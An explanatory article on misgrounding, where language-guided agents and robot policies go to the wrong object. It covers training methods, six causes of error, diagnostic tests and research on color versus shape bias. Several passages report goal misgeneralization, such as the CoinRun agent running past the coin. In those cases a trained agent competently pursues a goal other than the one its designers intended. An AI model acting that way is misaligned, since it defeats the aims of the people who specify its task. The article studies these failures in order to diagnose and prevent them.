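# Misgrounded instructions: when language-guided agents go to the wrong object

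## How an agent is given a goal in words

An instruction-following agent is a program or robot that receives a task in ordinary words, such as "go to the red key", and acts on what its camera or simulator shows. Some agents operate in small simulated worlds, where practice runs are inexpensive, and others control robot arms that pick up and place household objects. Most are neural networks that learn from reward or from examples, without anyone writing down what "red" or "key" refers to.

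An agent of this kind sometimes takes a sensible route to the wrong place. When told to reach the red key, it may go to a red ball, a blue key, or the spot where keys stood during its training. This error is called misgrounding. The agent links a word or phrase to the wrong object or feature, and so acts on the wrong thing. Roboticists study misgrounding because a robot must fetch the right object to be useful. AI safety researchers study it because they want to know when a trained system will pursue a goal other than the one its designers intended. In this case, the designers have stated the intended goal in the input.

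### The red-key room

A hypothetical agent trains in a simulated room with three objects. In every training episode, a red key is on the left, a blue ball is in the middle and a green box is on the right. Each episode has one instruction, which names one of the three objects, and after enough practice the agent reaches the named object every time. The agent is then put in a new room with a green box on the left, a red ball and a blue key near the agent, and the red key farthest away. The instruction is "go to the red key".

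At least four rules would have carried the agent through training without a mistake.

| Rule | Where it leads in training | Where it leads in the test room |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the nearest thing of the named color | red key | red ball |
| Go to the nearest thing of the named shape | red key | blue key |
| Go to the place where the named object usually stands | red key | green box |
| Go to the thing with both the named color and the named shape | red key | red key |

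The rules agree in training because each color, shape and place in the room belongs to exactly one object. They also agree on "the blue ball" and "the green box". Even a million more episodes in that room would not distinguish the rules, because they would agree in every one.

None of the four ignores the instruction. The training room looks the same whatever the instruction is, so an agent that ignored it would go to the right object about a third of the time.

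The room is invented, but errors like these turn up in robots. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies built on models pretrained on images and text. The tasks came from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. When the researchers swapped the requested object with another one and kept the instruction, five of the six closed the gripper almost exclusively at the old place, where the other object now lay. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. In the original scenes nobody could have seen this, because finding the object by sight and going to its usual place produce the same reach. (Three of the six turned out to follow the scene and barely respond to the words at all, which is a different fault from the position rule.)

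Color can also mislead a robot, though its effect is often hard to separate from that of position. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a lunch-packing task in which the experimenters replaced a red apple with a red block at the same spot. It reports that policies frequently tried to grasp the block, while π0.5 correctly left it alone in 85% of trials. Following color or following position would explain a grasp at the block equally well, so this test alone cannot show which the policies did.

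### The instruction as an input

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language-conditioned policy is learned, and it chooses actions based on what the agent observes and the instruction it received. It is usually written π(a | o, l), the probability of taking action a given observation o and instruction l. With six possible actions, as in the grid world described below, the policy produces six probabilities that add up to one, and the agent either draws an action according to these probabilities or takes the most likely one. The instruction usually stays fixed for the episode, while the observation changes at every step.

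Suppose the red key is straight ahead and the green box is to the right. Given the instruction "go to the red key", a good policy might assign a probability of 0.9 to "go forward". Given "go to the green box" and the same view, most of that probability should move to "turn right".

The notation has no term for an object. The formula allows actions to depend on the words without specifying how, and it treats two phrasings of the same request as different inputs. *VLA Grounder* (2026) uses this by searching among commands with the same meaning for those that make a robot policy behave better, without changing the policy's weights.

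### Training by reward and by imitation

The existing environment most similar to the red-key room is BabyAI, a two-dimensional grid world with colored keys, balls, boxes and doors. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues introduced it in 2018. The agent sees a seven-by-seven patch of cells in front of it and reads instructions such as "go to the red ball".

Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, lets the agent try actions and makes those that led to reward more likely. In BabyAI, an agent that completes its mission earns 1 − 0.9n/n_max, where n is the number of steps it took and n_max is the number allowed. An agent that finishes in a quarter of the allowed steps earns 0.775, and one that doesn't finish earns nothing. *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) used a simpler scheme in a simulated 3D room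 with two objects. The agent got a positive reward for finding or lifting the right object, and the episode ended immediately with no reward if it chose the wrong one.

Imitation learning trains the network on recorded demonstrations. At each step, the network receives the observation o and the instruction l, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the demonstrator's action a*. Training minimizes −log π(a* | o, l), averaged over all steps. BabyAI includes a hand-written bot that can demonstrate every task. For a level with one room and several objects, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that an agent needs between 148,500 and 193,200 demonstrations to succeed 99% of the time. Learning by reward took between 903,000 and 1,114,000 episodes.

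Either way, the training signal depends on what the agent does in the training scenes. In the red-key room, a demonstrator asked for the red key walks left, and the record of that walk would be the same if the demonstrator were looking for red things, for keys or for the left-hand wall. Reward doesn't distinguish these rules either, since an agent earns the same amount under all four.

The easiest level in BabyAI puts a single object in an empty room, and the paper points out that an agent can solve it without understanding any language. The words begin to matter when there is another object to go to. In one of Hill and colleagues' tasks, the room held two objects, and the wrong one could share either its color or its shape with the right one, so the agent needed both the color word and the shape word.

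### Inside a small agent

A small agent has an image encoder, a text encoder and a part that turns their combined output into an action. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained such an agent on BabyAI.

The image encoder is a convolutional network, partly pretrained on labeled photographs. It takes a 64-by-64-pixel image and produces lists of numbers that describe different regions of it. The text encoder turns each word into a vector of 100 numbers and condenses the whole sentence into a vector of 128 numbers. A step called cross-attention then combines the image and the sentence. The network uses the sentence vector as a query and scores each region of the image against it, and regions with high scores count for more in the result. Further layers reduce that result to six scores, one for each action, and a final function converts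 these into probabilities.

Milano and Nolfi trained this network to imitate the bot on 10,000 demonstrations covering 108 instructions, which combined six ways of phrasing an action, six colors and three shapes. The text encoder began with no knowledge of English, so anything the network learned about the word "red" came from the bot's movements. Because the objects and their positions varied at random between episodes, those movements gave separate information about color and shape. In the red-key room, they would not have given the same network that information.

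Hill and colleagues' agent is even simpler. It concatenates the outputs of the image and text networks and passes them to a memory unit, from which it computes the action probabilities. Neither agent has a component designed to mark the object that the words refer to. If the network does single out an object, it does so somewhere in its trained weights, and the designers have to search for it.

### Inside a vision-language-action model

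A VLA has the same kind of parts on a larger scale, and most of them are trained beforehand. *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the common design. A vision encoder cuts each camera image into a few hundred patches and turns each patch into a vector. A vision-language backbone processes those vectors together with the words of the instruction. In openly available models, the backbone usually has 2 to 7 billion parameters. An action module uses the result to produce a chunk, which is a short sequence of movements.

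A pretrained backbone is useful because it has already learned what apples and hammers look like from enormous numbers of captioned images, while robot demonstrations are scarce by comparison. RT-1, an influential robot policy that predates this approach, learned several hundred instructions from about 130,000 episodes that people recorded by steering 13 robots. Its successor, RT-2, started from a pretrained vision-language model and could pick up an object "that could be used as a hammer", which it had not learned from robot data. Developers now typically pretrain on mixed data, fine-tune on demonstrations and sometimes add a round of reinforcement learning on the robot's own successes and failures.

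Action modules differ in how they produce movements. RT-2 writes them as strings of whole numbers, in the same way that a language model writes text. Many current systems use flow matching, which turns random numbers into a movement in a few steps. ScaleVLA is a recent example. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in the paper named after it, compared backbones from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters, kept each backbone frozen and trained only the action side. During training they blend a demonstrated chunk A with random noise ε in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

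A^τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA

The action module learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration, so it is again learning by imitation. Its training error is a difference between numbers that describe movements and does not include the identity of the object at the end of the movement.

To follow an instruction, a VLA must link words to things in the scene, such as "red key" to a red key. This is called grounding. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) examines two prominent VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and notes that neither has a dedicated module for grounding. Both depend on whatever links the backbone formed in pretraining and kept, or changed, during robot training.

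A general-purpose model can also serve as the policy without a robot-specific action module. The Galbot Team (2026), in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write out robot actions as numbers. The model could do useful work this way, but it was slow. A 30-second walking run took 250 calls at about 40 seconds each, with the simulation paused during each call.

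### Referents, distractors and two kinds of failure

The object that an instruction picks out is its referent, and every other object in the scene is a distractor. This vocabulary predates language-guided agents. In *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, Dale and Reiter (1995) studied how a program should describe one thing among several, and treated each word of a description as a way to rule out some of the alternatives. A description succeeds when it fits the referent and no other object in the scene.

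By that standard "the red key" is a good description in both rooms, but an agent needs both words only in the test room. There, "red" rules out the blue key and the green box, and "key" rules out the red ball. In the training room either word alone rules out everything else, so an agent can succeed while ignoring the other.

The move from one room to the other is a change of distribution, meaning that the scenes the agent meets no longer follow the pattern of the scenes it trained on. Such changes can greatly reduce the success rate of even strong systems. ScaleVLA succeeded in 96.1% of episodes on the standard LIBERO tasks, but in only 45.1% when Yu and colleagues altered the objects or the surroundings. The lower figure was still the best result among the backbones they compared.

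A drop of that size does not show what went wrong. *What Matters, When?* (2026), a study of visual failures in robot policies, points out that a success rate cannot distinguish a robot that has lost a skill from one that applies an intact skill to the wrong object. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that scores the stages separately. Each scene has at least two objects or destinations that the robot could physically handle, but only one matches the instruction. In the picking tasks, half the score is for reaching the right object and half for lifting it. Zhao and colleagues count reaching a distractor as a grounding failure, and reaching the right object without lifting it as a control failure. GR00T N1.7 often reached the right object but failed to lift it.

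AI safety researchers make a similar distinction between capability misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation no longer acts competently toward any goal, and goal misgeneralization, in which it acts competently toward a goal other than the intended one. The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. They had expressed the goal only through reward, without giving the agent an instruction.

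Whether an agent fails because it lacks capability or because it has learned the wrong goal affects what a designer should do next. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. Improving that model should reduce failures of capability. But if the agent's learned measure of success is wrong, a better model may only make it more effective at reaching the wrong outcome.

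In the red-key room, the agent that walks to the red ball avoids the walls, takes a short path and stops at the ball. It can still navigate in the new room, so this could be a case of goal misgeneralization, in which the agent pursues the nearest red thing. It could also be a failure to tell balls from keys. The agent may have been pursuing the red key, while its image encoder represented the ball in a way that the rest of the network treated as a key. The path is the same in both cases, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

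## The ways an agent can end up at the wrong object

An agent that goes to the wrong object may have misperceived the room, misunderstood the instruction, or understood both and failed to act on them. Evaluators usually record only the behavior. *Spa-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for real robots, uses labels such as "wrong object", "correct category, wrong instance" and "control drift", which describe what the robot did. An error labeled "wrong object" can have at least six causes.

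### Errors in seeing the scene

The simplest cause is that the agent doesn't detect the right object. In the test room, for example, the red ball may hide the red key. If the agent's image processing misses the key, no later step can choose it. The agent then goes to something that partly fits the instruction, such as the red ball or the blue key, or it wanders.

Clutter can cause grounding errors in robots. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) shows a scene in which a mayonnaise bottle stood in front of a mustard bottle, and the system merged the two into one object. The robot still went for the mustard, but it approached badly and the gripper hit the bottle, which someone watching would probably have blamed on the robot's movement rather than on the merged objects.

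When attributes are swapped, the agent registers every object but assigns a color, shape or kind to the wrong one. If the network exchanges the colors of a red ball and a blue key, it represents a blue ball and a red key, so an agent told to go to the red object goes to the blue key. The agent is following the instruction, but it is relying on a false description of the room.

This error is hard to catch in robots. One simulated task in *MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks for an object by color and category. In 14 of 35 episodes, the first object the agent touched had only one of the two properties. Swapping attributes would produce that result, but so would following only one of the two words. Robots can also confuse objects that look alike. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5 often went for the wrong object in clutter when colors were similar, for example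 by mistaking an eggplant for a grape.

### Errors in using the words

An agent can mislearn a word by associating it with a feature that accompanied the object in training, instead of with the object itself. This can happen even when the agent sees the room correctly. Three of the four rules that fit the red-key training room are errors of this kind.

In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) produced such an error on purpose. They trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, to grasp whichever of five household objects was named, on a table divided into five regions. Each object appeared in three of the regions during training, and the researchers kept the other two for testing. The arm ended within 5 cm of the named object in every episode with a familiar pairing of object and region, but in only 2% of episodes with a new pairing. Since each name went with three regions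 in training, the arm must have used sight to choose among them, but it rarely found the object in the other two.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, found that π0.5 also tracked objects well but chose the wrong one. They swapped the objects' positions and also shifted them slightly. In all nine tests, the arm adjusted to the shift but followed whichever object was now in the familiar spot.

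When an agent ignores the instruction, the words have no effect on where it goes. This error could arise if every training episode in the red-key room had asked for the red key. The agent could then learn to go left whatever the instruction, and in the test room it would arrive at the green box. An agent that had learned "red key" as a name for the left-hand side would also go to the green box. The training as first described would not teach an agent to ignore the instruction, because the instruction varied between episodes.

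Changing the instruction but keeping the same room distinguishes these two agents. When told to go to the green box, the agent with the mislearned word goes right, where the box was in training. The agent that ignores instructions goes left again, which happens to be correct for this instruction.

Zhang and colleagues needed this comparison for their robot policies. Moving the requested object had not distinguished between the explanations, because the scene's usual task also took the arm to the object's old position. Only requesting a different object showed which policies were responding to the words. A cruder test replaces the instruction with nonsense. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a policy given "xxx" made almost the same movements as when it was asked for the salad dressing.

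### Errors in acting

An agent can also identify the right object without going to it. In this error, called the unused referent, the network encodes which object is the red key, but that information does not determine the agent's path.

*ProbeAct* (2026) looked for this in a robot policy called OpenVLA-OFT, over 300 simulated episodes with rearranged objects. The study used a probe, a simple model trained to read information from a network's internal activations, to estimate the target's position. In failed episodes, the gripper first closed about 35 cm from the target, while the probe's estimate was 10 to 12 cm off. In successful episodes, the estimate was 3.4 cm off. The internal estimate was therefore also worse in failed episodes, but by much less than the gripper's aim.

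Reading an object's name from a network is weaker evidence that the network has located the object than reading its position. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked four policies for a different object in a familiar scene, and the policies went for the original one in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. In the two policies they probed, the newly requested object could be read almost perfectly, but they took the readings from the network's processing of the instruction, which contains the object's name. This shows that the network retained the name, but leaves open whether it had located the object.

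The last cause is a failed movement. The agent chooses the red key and heads toward it, but gets stuck against the red ball and stops there. *FIT-MAC* (2026) reports both a wrong selection and a failed movement in a system that selects an object before moving. In one episode, the system selected the wrong bowl and grasped it cleanly. In another, it selected the right bowl, but the gripper repeatedly failed to grasp it. A failed movement can also deliver the wrong object. The real robots in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) sometimes picked up a neighbor of the selected object, or several objects at once.

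An agent that seems clumsy may have misread its instruction. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) told π0.5 to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl". The simulated robot usually grasped the cube and then let go well short of the bowl. The researchers took 21 of these moments and changed only the wording, keeping the images and the robot's state fixed. The policy still let go every time when they renamed the cube, but at most three times when they moved "in the bowl" next to the cube. It had apparently attached the destination to the banana alone.

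### Telling the errors apart

In the red-key room, a single episode rarely identifies the cause. A second observation, chosen to fit the suspected error, can do more.

| Error | What an observer sees | Errors that can look the same | What would separate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The agent goes to the red ball or the blue key, or wanders | Swapped attributes, mislearned word, unused referent | Put the red key in plain view but keep it farthest away. The agent now goes to it. |
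| Swapped attributes | The agent goes to the blue key | Missed object, mislearned word, unused referent | Paint the red ball green, so that the blue key has no red beside it. The agent now goes to the red key. |
| Mislearned word | The agent goes to the red ball, the blue key or the green box, depending on what it learned | All the others | Rearrange the room and ask for each object. The destination changes with the words but keeps following the same wrong feature. |
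| Ignored instruction | The agent goes where the room suggests, such as the green box on the left | Mislearned word, unused referent | Keep the room and change the words. The agent takes the same path. |
| Unused referent | The agent goes to any of the wrong objects | All the others | Read the network's activations. They single out the red key while the agent goes elsewhere. |
| Failed movement | The agent heads for the red key and ends at another object | All the others, if the observer notes only the end point | Move the obstacles off the path but leave them in the room. The agent reaches the red key. |

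These tests work best on an agent with a single fault, but real policies can have several. Zhang and colleagues found that in π0.5, attention from an object's name followed the object to its new position, while the arm mostly returned to the old position. The same network therefore tied the word to a place and underused the referent.

Not all six errors count as misgrounding. Swapped attributes and mislearned words always involve a wrong link between words and things. A missed object involves one when the agent settles for a substitute. An agent that ignores the instruction makes no link. In the other two errors, the agent makes the correct link but goes wrong afterward.

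### Behavior that only looks like misgrounding

Sometimes the instruction is at fault because it doesn't match exactly one object. The test room has two keys, so an agent told to "go to the key" hasn't misunderstood the instruction if it stops at the blue one. An agent told to "go to the blue ball" has no correct object to go to, because the room doesn't contain one. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) calls these an ambiguous referent and a missing referent, and argues that a robot should hold off on acting or ask in both cases.

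Models that plan for robots seldom held off on faulty instructions. The best model that Yeke and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so for 39.0% of 6,069 such instructions, which also included impossible and contradictory requests. Better prompting raised another model, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, from 16.5% to as much as 93.6%, so it could evidently recognize most of the problems but usually acted anyway by default.

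An agent may also have to search before it can know that an object is missing. In *VLN-NF* (2026), a navigation benchmark, the agent must explore the area named in the instruction before it answers that the object is not there, so visits to other objects along the way are part of the search. Standing still is evidence that a robot has refused an impossible request only if the robot can carry out a possible one, so *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) pairs each impossible request with a possible one from the same starting state. Scoring also has to allow for justified inaction. *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (2026) counts an episode as a success if the robot fetches an object that is present or defers when it is absent.

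Removing the named object can also help diagnose the error. When *LIBERO-PRO* removed the salad dressing, the robot closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle usually stood. If the robot had confused two bottles, it would have gone to the other one, so a habit tied to the place or the scene explains the error better.

A brief touch is another doubtful case, since an arm may brush against the blue key on its way to the red one. Li and colleagues therefore also record a stricter measure, which counts an object as chosen only once it has moved 5 cm. *Veo-Act* (2026) fails any episode in which the robot reaches a distractor first, even if it then goes to the right object. The same episode could therefore count as correct under one rule and wrong under the other.

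### Choosing and completing

A success rate records a one or a zero for each episode, and all six errors produce the same zero. It can also give credit by accident, as with the agent that ignores its instructions and ends up at the green box. Scoring the choice of object separately recovers some of the lost information. If an episode can succeed only when the agent has chosen the right object, then

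P(success) = P(right choice) × P(completion | right choice)

An agent with a 30% success rate could be choosing the correct object 30% of the time and always completing the action, or always choosing the correct object and completing the action 30% of the time. More practice at grasping might help in the second case but would not help in the first.

Robots show both patterns. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the policy π0 on 50 simulated tasks. Its gripper came near the right object in 84.5% of episodes, but it grasped the object in 54.4% and completed the task in 30.4%, or about 36% of the episodes in which it had approached the right object. The policy that Emukpere and colleagues trained had the opposite problem. With new pairings of object and region, it grasped something in 31% of episodes but never ended an episode holding the named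 object.

An agent's score for choosing the right object depends on what else it could have chosen. Fang and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the gripper came near the right object at any point, and some of their scenes contained only the object to pick up and the place to put it. When they added distractors and instructions that required common knowledge, the rate of correct choices fell to 38.9%.

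### What a wrong choice leaves open

Scoring an agent's choice of object separately from its movement can distinguish failed movements from other errors, but it cannot show why the agent chose wrongly. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a robot that commits to the wrong object may have misperceived the candidates or disregarded the instruction.

Running more episodes helps identify the cause only if the possible causes would produce different behavior. An agent that ignores the instruction and an agent that represents the referent but doesn't use it can act identically in every room and under every instruction. They then differ only in activations that never affect movement.

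A diagnosis based on behavior can be incomplete even when it is well supported. Abbas and Seraj asked π0.5 to stack a yellow block on a red one, and in 48 of 63 episodes the arm first went for a Rubik's cube with a yellow face. Rewording the instruction did not change this, and they classed the failure as perceptual. But inside the model's vision-language part, the activations for the two objects differed by 10 to 20 times their typical spread. In the part that generates movements, they differed by only two to three times the spread, not far above the 1.7 expected by chance. The model had distinguished the block from the cube, but little of that distinction reached the part that controls movement. Editing the weights to amplify the signal did not improve success, so this explanation has not yet been confirmed by a repair.

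In the red-key room, both explanations may be true. An agent that learned to go to the nearest red thing never needed to tell a key from a ball, and its network may not represent the difference. If it doesn't, the agent both misperceives the ball and has learned the wrong meaning for "red key".

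## Training that leaves the meaning of a goal open

Training leaves a goal open when several goals would have earned the same reward in every episode, as the four rules did in the red-key room.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines this condition exactly. Suppose the designers intend a goal U, and Ũ is some other goal. Training is ambiguous between them if, in every training situation, the policies that are best for U are exactly those that are best for Ũ. Training for U can then fully succeed and still produce a capable agent that pursues Ũ. The agent's mistake appears only in a new situation where every policy that is best for Ũ is poor for U. Demonstrations can leave a goal ambiguous in the same way.

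What the agent learns then depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to settle on one rule over another when both fit its data. The bias can come from the network's design, its starting weights, the format of its images or its earlier training. Experiments with colored shapes show that it is hard to predict which rule an agent will learn.

### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues, whose game-playing agent ran past the coin, also tested whether an agent would follow color or shape. They trained it from pixels, with no instruction in words, to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The line's position was random, so the agent could identify it only by its color or shape. They then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. This was the wrong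 goal if the designers meant lines, but the training rewards would have been exactly the same if they had meant yellow things.

The original test may not show that the agent prefers color to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this question by training over 1,000 agents and running them for more than 10 million episodes. They began by noting that the original test's software shrank each image from 512 to 64 pixels a side before the agent received it, which erased the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. In many test mazes, the gem was therefore probably the only object the agent could see.

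They therefore built a simpler maze, five cells by five, with no dead ends and with objects in pure colors that stayed visible. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the mazes it practices on. They then tested each agent in 1,000 new mazes. A trained agent needed 4 steps on average to reach an object, and an agent moving at random needed 96, so a long episode was a sign that the agent had lost its skill.

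An agent heading for one object may step on the other by accident, so the researchers also had to work out how often an agent with a full preference would reach its preferred object first. When they paired the yellow line with an invisible object, the agent stepped on the invisible one first about 20% of the time. They therefore treated reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it.

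Their first agent chose the yellow gem over the red line, as in the original experiment. The results differed when they changed the color of the line.

| Line offered against the yellow gem | What the 100 agents did |
|---|---|
| Red | Most strongly preferred the gem. Several had no preference but kept their skill. |
| Green | Many preferred the line and others preferred the gem. Most kept their skill. |
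| Blue | Some agents lost their skill. |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to the format of the images. The agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is bright in the red and green grids and dark in the blue one, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both, and earn the same reward. An agent that learned to rely on the green grid would go to a green line, while one that relied on the red grid would barely detect that line and would go to the gem.

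On this account, red lines should have divided the agents just as green ones did. The researchers suspected that the difference came from the maze's background textures, whose colors are uneven across the three grids. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines became much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference.

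If the choice of grid explains the apparent preference for color, an agent's choice between green and red lines should predict its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. A regression across the 100 agents gave an R² of 0.56, so the first preference accounted for a little over half of the variation in the second. The researchers expected a closer fit. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it had apparently learned something about shape too.

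Another result doesn't fit this explanation well. A red line on a black background is visible in only one grid, so agents trained on it should have only that grid to rely on. Yet when 100 such agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this.

### Whether the agent prefers color to shape

The 89% figure describes what one kind of agent did with one pair of objects, so it is weak evidence that agents generally rank color above shape. An agent might, for example, use only the green grid, on a black background, and look for a line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, it goes to the line and seems to prefer shape. If the line is red, the agent can't see it and goes to the gem, so it seems to prefer color. The agent follows the same rule in both cases, and neither "color" nor "shape" describes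 that rule well.

More recent agents have usually favored shape over color instead. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in mazes to reach an object with a fixed color and shape, then offered them pairs of other objects. The agents' preferences depended on the specific shape and color. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the color of the walls, had the least influence of any feature.

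Brown and Young fitted a small model that predicts these preferences from the training history. For an agent that starts with no preferences, the value of a new object after training on a goal is

value(x) ∝ x · M g

where g and x list the features of the goal and the new object as ones and zeros. M is a table of fitted numbers, each of which measures how much training on one feature raises the value of another. The entry for cross with itself is 8.88, for red with itself 4.52, and for red with cross −0.41. After training on a red cross, the cross shape therefore scores 8.88 − 0.41 = 8.47, and redness scores 4.52 − 0.41 = 4.11. For a diamond, the corresponding entries are 3.50 with itself and 0.35 with red, so after training on a red diamond the shape scores 3.85 and redness scores 4.87. The order has reversed, although nothing about the task has changed except the shape of the object.

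Earlier training also matters. When Brown and Young trained an agent on a red diamond and then on a red cross, it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. It could already find the new goal by its redness, so it had little need to learn the new shape. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, a weakness given how much the seed affected Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results, although comparing more than 100 training histories partly makes up for it.

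### Does naming the object remove the ambiguity?

The maze agents received no words. If every episode had included the same instruction, such as "go to the yellow line", the words would have carried no information, and an agent that started without any English would have learned nothing from them. In the red-key room the instruction does vary, but "red" and "key" still always occur together, so either word could refer to the color or the shape, just as the reward could be for either.

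Naming the object helps when training includes near misses, which are objects that fit only part of the description. When the goal is a red key, an agent that goes to the nearest red thing loses reward if a red ball is sometimes closer. An agent that goes to the nearest key loses reward if a blue key is sometimes closer, and an agent that goes to a fixed place loses reward if the red key moves around. If training leaves out any of these changes, the corresponding wrong rule still works. Going to the nearest red thing also still works if the red ball is always farther away than the red key.

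Brown and Young's model shows how a near miss changes what an agent learns. Suppose the goal is a red key and the other object is a red ball, and ignore any effect of training one feature on the value of another. Let p(key), p(ball) and p(neither) be the probabilities of the agent's three possible outcomes. Each step of training then changes the values of the features in these proportions:

- key: 1 − p(key)
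- ball: −p(ball)
- red: p(neither)

Once the agent always reaches one of the two objects, p(neither) is zero and redness stops gaining. The key shape keeps gaining as long as the agent sometimes goes to the ball. Without the ball in the room, redness and the key shape would gain equally. Brown and Young also trained some agents with an extra object present. When they fitted the model only to the other agents, it predicted the choices of the agents trained with the extra object nearly as well as when they fitted it to all the agents.

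In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn and colleagues (2023) studied a simple environment in which they could explicitly specify only some goals to the agent. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often couldn't explain why.

### Teaching an agent the word "dax"

Philosophers and psychologists knew about this problem long before anyone trained such agents. When an adult points at something and says a new word, the word could refer to the object, its color, its material or many other things. Children tend to assume that the word applies to other objects with the same shape, which psychologists call the shape bias.

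In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) ran the classic test for this bias on an agent in a simulated 3D room. In each episode, the agent got a one-word instruction and two objects. It earned 10 points for bumping into the right object and lost 10 for bumping into the wrong one. The word "dax" always went with a black pencil, and the agent never saw black things or pencils in any other context, so training included no near misses for "dax".

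In the test, the agent heard "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. Its choice depended on which other words it had learned:

| Other words in training | Choice for "dax" |
|---|---|
| 8 color words, no shape words | Strong bias toward color |
| 8 color words, 8 shape words | Bias toward color |
| 20 shape words, no color words | Bias toward shape |

The "dax" episodes were alike in all three cases, so the difference in results came from the rest of the vocabulary. An agent that has learned many shape words has learned to extract shape from images, and it applies that skill to the new word.

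The agent favored color when color words and shape words were equally common. Hill and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent receives color directly in the pixel values but has to learn to compute shape. Their measurements of activity inside the network are consistent with this, since color words drew mainly on the early layers of its image processing and shape words drew more on later ones. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trace a preference for color to the format of the images. This can't be the full explanation, however, because Brown and Young's agents also received color in the pixels and usually favored shape.

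Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, had found the opposite bias, toward shape, in networks trained to label photographs. Hill and colleagues attribute this to the labels, because the training photographs have many more categories defined by shape than by color. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, support the view that such a bias can come from the data. Their simple networks developed a shape bias after seeing as few as three examples of each of four object categories.

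Models already trained on large amounts of text and images have their own biases about what a new word means. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) showed three such models a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", then asked for the name of a yellow cube. In this and similar tests, the models tended overall to go by shape. For new names, this tendency was stronger when the models saw photographs than when they read descriptions. In written descriptions, the models also gave more weight to shape when it was mentioned first, as in "an object that has shape cube and color red", than when color was.

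Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, compared five vision-language models with people. They gave an object an invented name, altered its picture in up to 20 steps, and asked both groups to rate from 1 to 7 whether the name could still apply. Shifting the color hardly lowered the ratings of most models, while removing parts lowered them sharply. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating was below 3, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. One of the models, Qwen2-VL, agreed in 30% of cases that two entirely different objects could have the same name.

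These tests didn't involve robots, and they used models older than the best current ones. But a vision-language-action model is built on a backbone of this kind, so it begins robot training with some tendency to apply a name to other objects of similar shape. If the robot's demonstrations contain no near misses, nothing in them will correct that tendency where it is wrong.

### How much contrast is enough

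A few contrasting training episodes can help considerably. In CoinRun, the coin originally always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put it in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much less likely to run past it in the test. Randomizing its position in more levels helped further.

They also calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin would hit it by accident. Even agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed it less often than such an agent would, so the coin had some influence on them, and ambiguous training had not taught them simply to go right.

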